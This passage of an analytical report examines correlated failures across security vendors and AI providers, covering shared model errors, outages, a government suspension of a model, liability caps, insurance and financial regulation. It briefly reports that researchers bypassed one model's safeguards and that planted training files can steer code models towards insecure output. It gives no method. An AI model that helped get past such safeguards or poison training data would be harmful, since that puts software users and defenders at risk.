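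The main cause was one geometry mistake in the part of the task that checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them when they lie nearly in a line. Two programs that shared this mistake always failed together, but other pairs might hardly ever do so. An average r would describe neither kind of pair well.

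Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting protected well against that program because the other two in its group could outvote it. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failures, because at least two members usually shared the circle mistake.

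Picking a good supplier worked better than voting. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the first tests handled the million inputs without a failure. But a customer can't always tell in advance which supplier is good, and voting helps protect against a bad choice.

The experiment covered a single task and did not test outages, so its r is not the r for two security companies. A larger comparison, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), also found that mixing suppliers helps only a little. A vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

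### Mistakes that different AI models share

Suppose the clinic's monitoring firm checks software with Anthropic's model and then with OpenAI's. The second check adds little if both models tend to miss the same flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. If this pattern holds for security, a customer that replaces two suppliers with two more accurate ones will see fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike.

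This 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question, so it is not the r in the formula. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to what a buyer wants to know. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% matters for finding flaws because a security team doesn't need the models to agree. If one model reports a flaw and an engineer can use it to break into a test machine, the flaw is real even if 14 other models missed it. Using several models therefore helps more with finding flaws that someone can confirm than with questions whose answers nobody can check.

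Confirming the models' reports takes time, though. The tests in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) included 78 pieces of flawed code and 72 sound ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 caught 71 of the flawed pieces but wrongly flagged 26 of the sound ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 70 and wrongly flagged 20. A team that investigates everything either model flags will catch at least 71 of the flawed pieces but will also have to check between 26 and 46 false alarms.

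All seven models, including one that specialises in security, also got some of the same code samples wrong. Their error rates ran from about 13% to 29%. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have been wrong on the same sample about once in 58,000 samples, but the main test had only 150. One cause of the shared errors was that models confused weak encryption with passwords written into the code.

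Other tests found more variety in which flaws models catch. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), models often missed flaws that others caught, and even copies of one model saved at different stages of training caught different flaws. Aisle found flaws in curl that Mythos Preview missed, which also suggests that a second tool can catch additional flaws.

Models seem to differ less in which flaws they can fix than in which they can find. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws, and only two of the flaws were fixed by exactly one model. The models mostly succeeded on the same easy cases. A second model may therefore help the monitoring firm find more flaws without helping it fix them, although the 14 included small models that are now well out of date.

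Similar mistakes become more serious when one family of models both writes software and checks it. Suppose a model puts a flaw in 4% of the features it writes, and a checking model misses 10% of the flaws that people planted but 30% of those the first model made. Then 1.2% of features reach customers with a flaw (4% × 30%), while an outsider using the 10% miss rate would expect only 0.4%. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the two miss rates, here 3, for each pair of tools, because the vendor's name is a poor guide to whether two tools make similar mistakes. Two vendors may have trained their models on much the same public code.

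Attackers can also exploit shared training data. Ghanem cites research showing that a few planted files can steer a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions, so files planted in public code could affect several companies' models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where AI agents built on similar models share a weakness to the same input.

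Ghanem finds that the most reliable remedy is a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof that a program cannot read beyond its own memory. Such a proof does not depend on what a model learned from public code. However, proof tools cover only some kinds of flaw, and they can't detect errors in the program's written requirements.

### When the model is unavailable

Two services that depend on one AI company can also stop together. On 5 August 2026, errors began at about 3 a.m. New York time across Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and all four models were working again about nine hours later (McNeal, *Is Claude down for you?*, 2026). NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?* lists several more incidents between 18 and 24 August. The last ran from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC and affected both Anthropic's own apps and the connection through which other companies' products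 use its models (Anthropic, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026).

Errors of this kind slow a service down but may not stop it completely. A firm that scans software for flaws can rerun the scan later, but a firm whose AI sorts alerts overnight can't wait. If it receives 200 alerts an hour and its two analysts can each check 15 by hand, they fall 170 behind every hour, and an outage of nearly three hours leaves about 470 unread. In Britain, the outage on 24 August ended shortly after 8:30 a.m., about when a clinic opens.

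A government order can also make a model unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing them. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

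The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but if its claim was right, a defender who lost Fable 5 could have used another company's model to find those flaws the same evening.

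Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported on 27 June that trusted American firms had regained Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described as a fragile truce. It had a stricter filter, which Anthropic admitted would block more harmless requests during routine coding. A customer could therefore regain the model and still find that the filter blocked some work the model had done before.

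Developers themselves can also cut off customers, as Anthropic did with Chinese-controlled companies. Unlike the June suspension, that ban has no end date, so those companies need a permanent replacement.

A useful reserve for an outage may be useless in a withdrawal, and the reverse is also true:

| Reserve for a customer that relies on Fable 5 | Outage of 24 August | Withdrawal of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
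| Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model | Had errors too | Still available |
| Fable 5 bought through a second cloud company | May have worked | Not available |
| A model from another American developer | Probably worked | Still available |
| A model on the customer's own computers | Worked, if already set up | Still available |

In the second row, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5 through their clouds, so a customer could buy it from two of them and feel well protected, but the June order removed it from every seller. The third row would change if a future order covered all American developers. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer, so an order from one government could affect both Anthropic and OpenAI.

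Two providers may also depend on the same cloud host. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage. Their staff may only have lost email, as other customers did, but a buyer who wants two independent models should ask where each one runs. The article also reports that an October power failure at a Google site in London affected HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. Someone who kept accounts at two of those banks in case one failed might have had trouble with both.

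### What a small organisation can afford

Published figures for the cost of outages mostly describe large businesses. Haranas quotes an average of $1.85 million an hour for a high-impact outage, which would ruin the clinic within an hour. For a small organisation, the cost of a second provider matters as much as the cost of an outage.

Suppose a provider failure costs the clinic £100,000 and happens in 0.5% of years, so its expected loss is £500 a year. With a correlation of 0.1 between the two providers' failures, a second provider cuts this to about £52, saving £448 a year. A second email system at £5 a month for each of forty staff would cost £2,400 a year. Even if the failures were completely independent, the saving would rise only to about £498, so the correlation hardly affects the clinic's decision. It matters much more to the hospital across town, which has to treat the clinics' patients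 when both providers fail and every clinic closes at once.

A second provider helps only if the customer can switch to it when the first fails. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, customers who wanted to route around it often could not log in to the control panel they needed to do so. If the switch fails one time in ten, the clinic loses service in about 0.097% of years instead of 0.052%. Rehearsing the switch on a quiet afternoon once a year could remove much of that extra risk.

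Cheaper measures can do more for the clinic because they address its larger losses. The next table assumes that a provider's failure closes the clinic for a day once every ten years and costs £10,000, and that a major attack happens in 2% of years and costs £500,000. The prices and effects are guesses, which a clinic could replace with its own figures.

| Measure | Cost a year | Expected loss prevented a year |
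|---|---|---|
| Second provider for email and records, ready to take over | £12,000 | £810 |
| Offline copy of the records, tested twice a year | £1,500 | £6,000 |
| Printed appointments and phone numbers each evening | £600 | £900 |

The offline copy is worth £6,000 if it cuts the cost of an attack from £500,000 to £200,000. The clinic would still have to rebuild its computers, and the copy could not stop thieves from publishing records they had already taken. The copy also has to stay disconnected. If a backup is always online under the same password, an intruder could lock or delete it along with the originals, which pushes r close to 1. If nobody tests the copy and it fails to restore one time in three, its value drops to £4,000.

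The paper list saves £500 a year if it halves the cost of a day's closure, and another £400 if it saves £20,000 during the first days after an attack. Almost nothing that disrupts a cloud provider would also disrupt the list, since it doesn't need electricity, a login or a network. Staff can see patients, take notes and type them in later. But paper can't show last year's scan or check for drug interactions, so doctors would have to postpone some appointments, and the list is more useful for a day than for a week.

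A two-person physiotherapy practice may be able to replace most of what it would lose in an outage with a paper diary and an encrypted offline disk, but a hospital could not run on these for long.

Losing the monitoring firm is harder to cover by hand, because nobody at the clinic can watch for intruders. In 2025, SentinelOne's customers could not see their alerts for seven hours. A clinic among them could have switched off remote access and kept its computers offline until the console returned. At night, this would have been a small inconvenience. During opening hours, it would also have cut off email and any records kept in the cloud, so the clinic would have had to choose between disrupting appointments and staying online unmonitored.

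## Who pays after a shared failure

When a provider's failure closes the clinic for a day, standard contracts leave the clinic with nearly all of the £10,000 loss. An insurer may cover some of that, but the terms suit a long outage at a large company better than one lost day at a small one.

### What the contracts promise

Clause 10.1 of CrowdStrike's standard terms rules out compensation for "lost profits, revenue, or savings" and for lost data. It limits any other liability to the fees for the product over the subscription. Suppose a clinic pays £60 a year for each of thirty computers on a one-year subscription. It could recover at most £1,800, and only for losses that the clause does not rule out. It could not recover the revenue lost from a day of cancelled appointments, though it might recover a technician's bill for repairing the computers.

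CrowdStrike also warrants that Falcon will run without errors. If it doesn't, the company must either "use commercially reasonable efforts to provide a work-around or correct such Error" or end the subscription and refund the unused part. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file of July 2024 after 78 minutes, so it could argue that it had kept this promise while most customers' computers were still down. Customers accept that CrowdStrike does not guarantee that it will find every threat. People outside the contract, such as the clinic's patients, have no rights under it.

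These terms apply only if the customer has no other agreement with CrowdStrike. An airline can negotiate one, but a clinic usually accepts the standard terms. Elizabeth Burgin Waller, an American lawyer, told Business Insider after the outage that customers on the standard terms could expect no more than a refund.

Cloud contracts are similar. Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS (2026) supplies its services "as is" and caps its liability at the previous 12 months' fees. It accepts no liability for lost revenue or for the services being unavailable, apart from service credits, which are discounts on the customer's bill. Suppose a mail-order pharmacy pays AWS $20,000 a month and loses sales in an outage. The cap is $240,000, but the agreement excludes lost sales, so the pharmacy can claim only service credits. If its service terms return 10% of the month's bill, it gets $2,000. Sinnet,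 which runs AWS's Beijing region, instead credits the charges for the period lost, so a 30-hour outage in a 30-day month would return $833.

Customers normally have to ask for a credit. The 2021 terms for Humio, a CrowdStrike-owned service for searching computer records, gave its customers 30 days to claim one in writing and made the credit their "sole and exclusive remedy". A small business with nobody reading its contracts could easily miss the deadline.

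A customer can also be liable to its provider. If the clinic kept its records on AWS and a patient sued AWS over the clinic's use of the service, the agreement would require the clinic to defend AWS, as far as the law allows.

The same agreement applies to frontier models that customers buy through AWS, and a model's developer may add its own terms. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, unless it has to act sooner to comply with the law. When the US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, customers on these terms had no claim for lost revenue.

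A managed security provider adds another contract with its own limits. Under one package of BT's service for running Falcon, the systems BT's analysts use can automatically isolate an infected computer. The customer then has to clean the computer, and BT accepts no liability if the customer does this badly.

Breach warranties are the main exception to these limits. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts filed in March 2026, describes a limited warranty that covers certain costs if a customer of Falcon Complete, its managed service, suffers a cybersecurity breach. CrowdStrike has insured itself against these claims and has had no material costs from them. The warranty would be little help after a faulty update, because a crash without an intruder is not a breach.

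### What an insurer pays on a $300,000 loss

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses while it can't work. Contingent business interruption insurance does the same when the cause is a failure at a supplier. Three terms limit the payment. The waiting period is the number of hours at the start of an outage for which the insurer pays nothing. The retention is the part of the loss that the customer pays first. A sublimit caps the payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit.

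Suppose an AWS outage lasts 30 hours and costs the Ohio pharmacy $10,000 an hour. The pharmacy's insurance policy has a ten-hour waiting period, a $25,000 retention and a $100,000 sublimit for supplier failures.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total loss | $300,000 |
| Loss after the ten-hour wait | $200,000 |
| Loss after the retention | $175,000 |
| Insurer's payment, held down by the sublimit | $100,000 |
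| Service credit from AWS | $2,000 |
| Loss left with the pharmacy | $198,000 |

The pharmacy bears about two thirds of the loss despite having a contract and a policy that both respond. The ten-hour wait is realistic, since CyberCube told Howard that 8 to 12 hours is common for this kind of cover. The other terms are illustrative, and changing them shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Insurer pays | Pharmacy bears |
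|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $198,000 |
| Wait of 8 or 12 hours | $100,000 | $198,000 |
| Sublimit of $500,000 | $175,000 | $123,000 |
| Outage of 12 hours, costing $120,000 | $0 | $118,000 |
| Policy covers only attacks | $0 | $298,000 |

In a long outage, the sublimit matters most, and a shorter waiting period would not increase the payment to this pharmacy. In a short outage, the waiting period and the retention can reduce the payment to zero. With a ten-hour waiting period, Cloudflare's failure of November 2025 and SentinelOne's seven-hour failure would both have ended before coverage began. The AWS outage of October 2025 would have left about four insured hours. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 would have left about eight, counting only the roughly 18 hours that CyberCube classed as severe disruption.

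The waiting period is especially hard on organisations that open only during the day. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out at 5:09 a.m. British time on a Friday, so a ten-hour wait would have ended at 3:09 p.m. If the clinic was due to close at 5:30, only about a quarter of the day's £10,000 loss would have come after the wait. That is less than a £5,000 retention, so the insurer would have paid nothing.

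Many policies would not have paid at all. Mario de Cicco of Morningstar DBRS told Howard that some cover only malicious attacks. After the CrowdStrike outage, the law firm Reed Smith wrote that a claim was more likely to succeed if the policy included "system failure" cover. The distinction mattered again in November 2026. *Four major US outages in five days and none was a cyberattack* (Wood, 2026) reported that the organisations involved blamed technical faults each time. Law360's *Microsoft Outage Could Trigger New Biz Interruption Disputes* warned of complex litigation over cover.

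Many cyber policies also exclude losses from war and from failures of basic infrastructure, such as the electricity grid or the internet's main lines. The policy's wording determines whether a cloud company counts as infrastructure. After drones hit AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026, an insurer could have relied on the war exclusion instead of the infrastructure one.

### When the insurer disagrees

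How an insurer classifies a loss can affect the payment more than the size of the loss does. Warren Henry Automobiles, an American luxury car dealer, lost business because of a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Its insurer, At-Bay, agreed that it had a loss. The dealer is suing, alleging that At-Bay put the loss in the wrong category and so limited the payment to $1 million instead of $5 million (Romero (2026), in *Luxury dealer sues At-Bay over $4M ransomware coverage gap*). No court has ruled on the claim yet.

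United Airlines had unusually good cover when the CrowdStrike update grounded its flights. It put its covered loss at $113.7 million, and eight insurers together provided up to $200 million of cover above the first $50 million, which the airline had to bear itself. Even if all eight paid, United would bear 44% of the loss. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid and that United is suing the eighth, Homesite, for $5 million.

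The dispute is mainly about $20.4 million that United spent on passengers, including meals, hotels and travel credits. United says the US Department of Transportation required these payments, and its policy had a clause covering compensation it was legally liable to pay. Homesite calls the payments voluntary. Homesite's layer of insurance starts once losses pass $95 million, according to ch-aviation. Without the passenger payments, United's loss would be $93.2 million, so Homesite would owe nothing.

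Homesite also alleges that United has already recovered money from third parties and is counting it towards the retention. If a provider had paid United $10 million, for example, and that money counted towards the retention, the insurers would owe $63.7 million and United would bear $40 million. If the money reduced the loss first, the insurers would owe $53.7 million and United would bear the full $50 million retention. Homesite relies on a clause that bars payment for losses already "collected" from an outside provider (Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Mediation failed in April 2026, and the court scheduled a status hearing for September.

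Such disputes can last for years, which is too long for a pharmacy that needs $100,000 to pay its staff, even if an airline can wait. After a computer failure in July 2016 disrupted about 475,000 Southwest Airlines customers, the insurer Liberty refused to pay under a $10 million policy that covered losses above $50 million. A federal court sided with Southwest on the meaning of a covered loss in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

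### Why insurers limit cover for shared failures

Insurance works by spreading losses across customers who do not all claim at once. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) explains why this is difficult for cyber risk. It distinguishes correlation inside one firm, where a fault hits many of its computers together, from correlation across the firms an insurer covers. Correlation inside a firm makes its losses more extreme, so the firm wants insurance more, while correlation across firms makes the insurer's losses more extreme, so the insurer has to charge more. Insurance therefore works best for events that severely damage one firm but don't affect the others, such as sabotage by an employee. A faulty update to a shared product causes losses that are correlated both within firms and across them.

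The earlier example of 1,000 organisations shows how much this can add to the price. Suppose an insurer covers all of them and pays £100,000 for each serious failure. It holds enough capital to pay claims in a one-in-250 year, and its investors want 8% a year on that capital. The premium has to cover average claims and that return.

| Who defends the 1,000 organisations | Average claims a year | Claims in a one-in-250 year | Premium for each |
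|---|---|---|---|
| Each defends itself | £1 million | £1.9 million | About £1,150 |
| Ten providers that fail independently | £500,000 | £10 million | £1,300 |
| One provider | £500,000 | £100 million | £8,500 |

Customers of the single provider are half as likely to fail as organisations that defend themselves, yet their insurance costs more than seven times as much. Few would pay £8,500 to cover an expected loss of £500. A £10,000 sublimit for supplier failures would cut the premium to £850 but leave each customer to bear 90% of its loss. Insurers may therefore set low sublimits because they understand how many claims one supplier failure could cause, rather than out of meanness.

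The insurer could also spread its risk by covering customers of many different providers. This becomes harder as providers merge, or when the insurer can't tell which platforms its customers' monitoring firms use. The broker Marsh Re told Howard that the Microsoft outage highlighted accumulation risk, the risk of many customers claiming at once, even though individual claims would be small.

Insurers have coped with the shared failures so far. Within about two weeks of the CrowdStrike crash, more than 200 of Marsh's clients had warned of possible claims, according to Fortune (2024), but CyberCube said the event was far smaller than the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital. Part of the reason is that policies left much of the loss with customers, so a good year for insurers does not mean that the wider economy lost little.

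Under a state backstop, the government would pay claims above a threshold. In 2022, the US Treasury asked for comments on a federal insurance response to catastrophic cyber incidents. If the state paid everything above £20 million in the example with one provider, the insurer would need only a fifth of the £100 million in capital, and its premium would fall from £8,500 to £1,700. The state would pay an average of £400,000 a year, or £400 for each organisation. The total cost falls because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of paying investors to keep the rest of the capital ready.

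The saving comes with a transfer of risk to taxpayers, who would bear 80% of the worst-case losses. Some of them, such as the physiotherapists next door to the clinic, may not be able to afford the insurance that the state supports. A backstop could also make large providers less careful, since the government would pay for part of the damage they cause. Charging each provider a fee based on how many insured customers depend on it would answer both objections better than a general tax, but outsiders would find those numbers hard to check.

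### What the CrowdStrike outage cost, and whom

Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion, of which $540 million to $1.08 billion, or 10% to 20%, was insured. The companies therefore bore at least 80% of the loss before any payment from CrowdStrike. Smaller companies probably bore a larger share of their losses, because they are less likely to have policies like United's.

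CrowdStrike recorded much smaller expenses from the incident, $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, both after expected insurance payments. The total, $177.8 million, is about 3% of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. It includes legal and professional fees as well as any money that reached customers, but not the cost of the "customer commitment packages" CrowdStrike offered after the outage. CrowdStrike also offered certain customers settlements, which it described as immaterial in size and which its insurers will cover in full.

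Few customers seem to have left. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that its retention rates had risen, whether or not extra purchases by existing customers are counted. Its annual recurring revenue had reached $6.26 billion by the end of October, up 27% (secwatch.observer, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*, 2026). Customers may have stayed because they still thought Falcon was the best product, because the packages were generous, or because replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky. Only the first reason would mean the market had judged CrowdStrike's care to be good enough.

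Most of the lawsuits have failed or are unfinished:

| Who sued whom | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Passengers sued CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025; appeal failed in May 2026 |
| Shareholders sued CrowdStrike over its public statements | Dismissed in January 2026, with no appeal |
| Delta sued CrowdStrike | Part of the case survives; the sides were exchanging evidence in March 2026 |
| Passengers sued Delta over refunds | A judge let the case proceed in May 2025 |
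| United sued Homesite | Unresolved |

The passengers lost because the federal Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services. A US district court in Texas ruled that the Act applied even though the passengers had sued CrowdStrike rather than an airline, according to CrowdStrike (2025). On appeal, the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. That left passengers with whatever they could get from the airlines. United's $20.4 million comes to about $100 for each of its 200,000 stranded passengers. The US government has closed its investigation into how Delta handled the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

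Delta's suit against CrowdStrike is the main test of whether a large customer can recover more than a liability cap allows. Delta says it lost about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million, or 2% of that (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike has also sued in federal court, relying on a clause in its contract with Delta that limits damages (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2024).

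In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in sending out the update (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). Courts often refuse to apply a cap on damages in cases of gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, still expected the case to fail or the court to cap damages at a few million dollars, 2LT reported. An award of the full $500 million would equal about a month of CrowdStrike's recurring revenue.

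Insurers that have paid claims may also try to recover the money from the provider. On 13 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived two such suits against Blackbaud, a software company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, explained that insurers could seek their policyholders' losses collectively. A single case on behalf of hundreds of small customers could be worth bringing even if no customer's individual case would be. But an insurer that sues in a customer's place normally has only that customer's rights, so a liability cap that binds the customer would usually bind the insurer too. The court decided only that the insurers had made an adequate claim, and did not decide whether Blackbaud owed them money.

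### Whether liability caps are a good bargain

Providers can defend liability caps by arguing that full liability would make their products much more expensive. In the insurance example, covering 1,000 customers of one provider cost £8,500 each because they all claimed together. A provider that promised to pay those losses itself would also face all the claims together, and it could not spread the risk across other providers' customers. CrowdStrike held $5.37 billion in cash at the end of October 2026, almost exactly what Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's 2024 failure cost the Fortune 500. Paying that in full could have left it without the cash to keep protecting its customers.

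Caps on a provider's liability also stop small customers from subsidising large ones. Suppose a clinic and an airline's check-in desk each buy thirty licences. A failure costs the clinic £10,000 and the airline £1 million, and happens in 0.5% of years, so their expected annual losses are £50 and £5,000. If the provider covered both losses and charged the same price per computer, it would have to add £2,525 to each annual bill, and the clinic would pay about fifty times its expected loss. The airline can buy insurance for its own losses more cheaply than the provider can, since it knows what an hour of delay costs.

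Customers also need a reason to prepare. CrowdStrike's lawyer asked why other airlines had recovered much faster than Delta. A customer that expected full compensation would have less reason to pay for spare systems or rehearse a recovery.

The objection is that a provider that would pay little after a failure has little reason to prevent a large loss. Suppose the provider charges each of its 1,000 customers £2,000 a year, and a failure costs each of them £100,000. Better testing would cost £200,000 a year and cut the chance of a failure from 0.5% to 0.1%.

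| What a failure costs the provider | Yearly saving to the provider from better testing | Worth £200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of a year's fees, £2 million | £8,000 | No |
| Refund, and a quarter of customers leave for ten years | £28,000 | No |
| Every customer's full loss, £100 million | £400,000 | Yes |

Customers would pay an extra £200 each for the testing, because it would save each of them £400 a year on average. But they can't easily see how a provider tests, so a rival could skip the testing, charge less and look just as safe. The cap does harm mainly because this kind of care is hard to see.

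CrowdStrike's record partly supports both arguments. Its bill was only about 3% of the estimated loss, yet it began releasing these files in stages after the outage, so publicity, lawsuits and the fear of losing customers did have an effect. But its customers had no contractual power to demand staged releases before the outage.

Raising the cap would not solve the problem in this example. The provider would have to risk £50 million, 25 times its yearly fees, before testing saved it more than it cost, and it would need a lot of expensive capital to back a promise that large. A better rule would keep the cap for providers that test an update on a small group first and remove it for those that don't. Skipping the test would then expose the provider to £500,000 a year in expected losses, so it would pay the £200,000 for testing. A provider that tested first would rarely have to pay more than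 the cap, so its prices would barely rise.

In its gross negligence claim, Delta asks a Georgia court to apply something close to this rule, but after the event and for one customer. Nearly two years after the crash, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike's testing was bad enough to count as gross negligence. The clinic could not afford to bring such a case to recover £10,000. It would also have to sue in Santa Clara County, California, under CrowdStrike's standard terms, unless a regional schedule changes them.

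## What regulators require of dominant providers

The clinic can't negotiate its contract with CrowdStrike, so better terms would have to come from the law. British and EU regulators now supervise some large providers directly, but only to protect banks, insurers and other financial firms. A new EU law will also let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker, but neither measure would compensate the clinic for a lost day of work.

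### Oversight under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It sets rules for testing systems, reporting incidents and managing technology suppliers. It also lets the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a supplier as critical. A&L Goodbody's *DORA* summarises the four criteria they use: how much the supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, how critical the work it supports is, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

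To designate critical technology providers, the European Supervisory Authorities started with registers of financial firms' technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These registers, which clinics do not keep, also cover important subcontractors, so supervisors can spot a platform that many banks use through different suppliers.

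On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). None is a specialist security company. The list also omits Cloudflare, whose network failed on the day it was published. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) thought that some omitted providers arguably met the criteria, and that supervisors might reach them by examining the designated companies' subcontractors.

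Each designated provider has a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. According to Legiscope, a provider that refuses information or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

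The penalty does not apply to a provider that answers every question but rejects the overseer's recommendations. If a provider refuses a recommendation to release updates in stages, for example, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The threat of such an order may persuade the provider, but if it doesn't, the banks must pay to replace the service.

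Overseers also have less power outside the EU. If they can't inspect a site there, Article 36 of the law, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires them to rely on the documents they have and explain what they could not check. Risk managers doubted how far the regime would reach American cloud companies, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). There are also few overseers: PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number at about 30, or fewer than two for each provider, though national supervisors add staff to the inspection teams.

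### The UK's critical third parties

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created powers for this oversight in 2023. The Treasury chooses which providers to designate as critical third parties, and the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority write and enforce the rules for them.

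The Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle companies that serve Britain. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). As in the EU, none of the designated firms is a specialist security company or AI developer.

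Designated providers must test themselves against severe scenarios, report incidents, assess their own resilience and accept reviews by outside experts (Thomas, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). Regulators can publicly censure a provider or restrict its services to financial firms. But they oversee only the systemic services that a provider sells to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). If Microsoft's email failed at a bank and a clinic on the same morning, only the bank would have a regulator with the power to question Microsoft about it. The clinic would still benefit if Microsoft responded by improving servers that both customers use.

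### AI models and the resilience gap

At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. Officials there thought specialist developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported no timetable. The Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, has called for the Treasury to designate AI and cloud providers under the UK regime (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026)), but the Treasury has so far designated only cloud companies. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI are outside both regimes.

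Meanwhile, American and European regulators questioned the providers' customers in October, asking banks about AI agents, Chinese models and their plans for recovering from cyber attacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*). The answers matter because outside suppliers' AI is already in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to firms, in the UK financial sector, according to the official survey covered by Wraight (2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

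*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that a firm can comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act, which concern whether a system is accurate, fair and safe, and still fail resilience rules, which concern whether a service keeps running when a system fails. For example, a bank could use a fair, well-documented model to sort its security alerts but have no other way to sort them if the model disappeared, as Fable 5 did in June 2026.

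Shelby also points out that a model can fail without stopping. Suppose a bank sets a limit of four hours without alert sorting, and an update to its supplier's model cuts the share of real intrusions it flags from 90% to 70%. The bank stays within its limit because the service never goes offline. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps failed in a similar way for nine months in 2025, when some login records stopped reaching it.

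The paper proposes that a firm list the AI behind each important service, then classify each use by how much it matters and how easily the firm could replace the AI. The examples in the top row are Shelby's.

| | No workable fallback | Another model, or a way to work without one |
|---|---|---|
| Matters a lot | Tier 1: payment monitoring, after the bank scrapped its old rules engine | Tier 2: a customer assistant backed by a staffed call centre |
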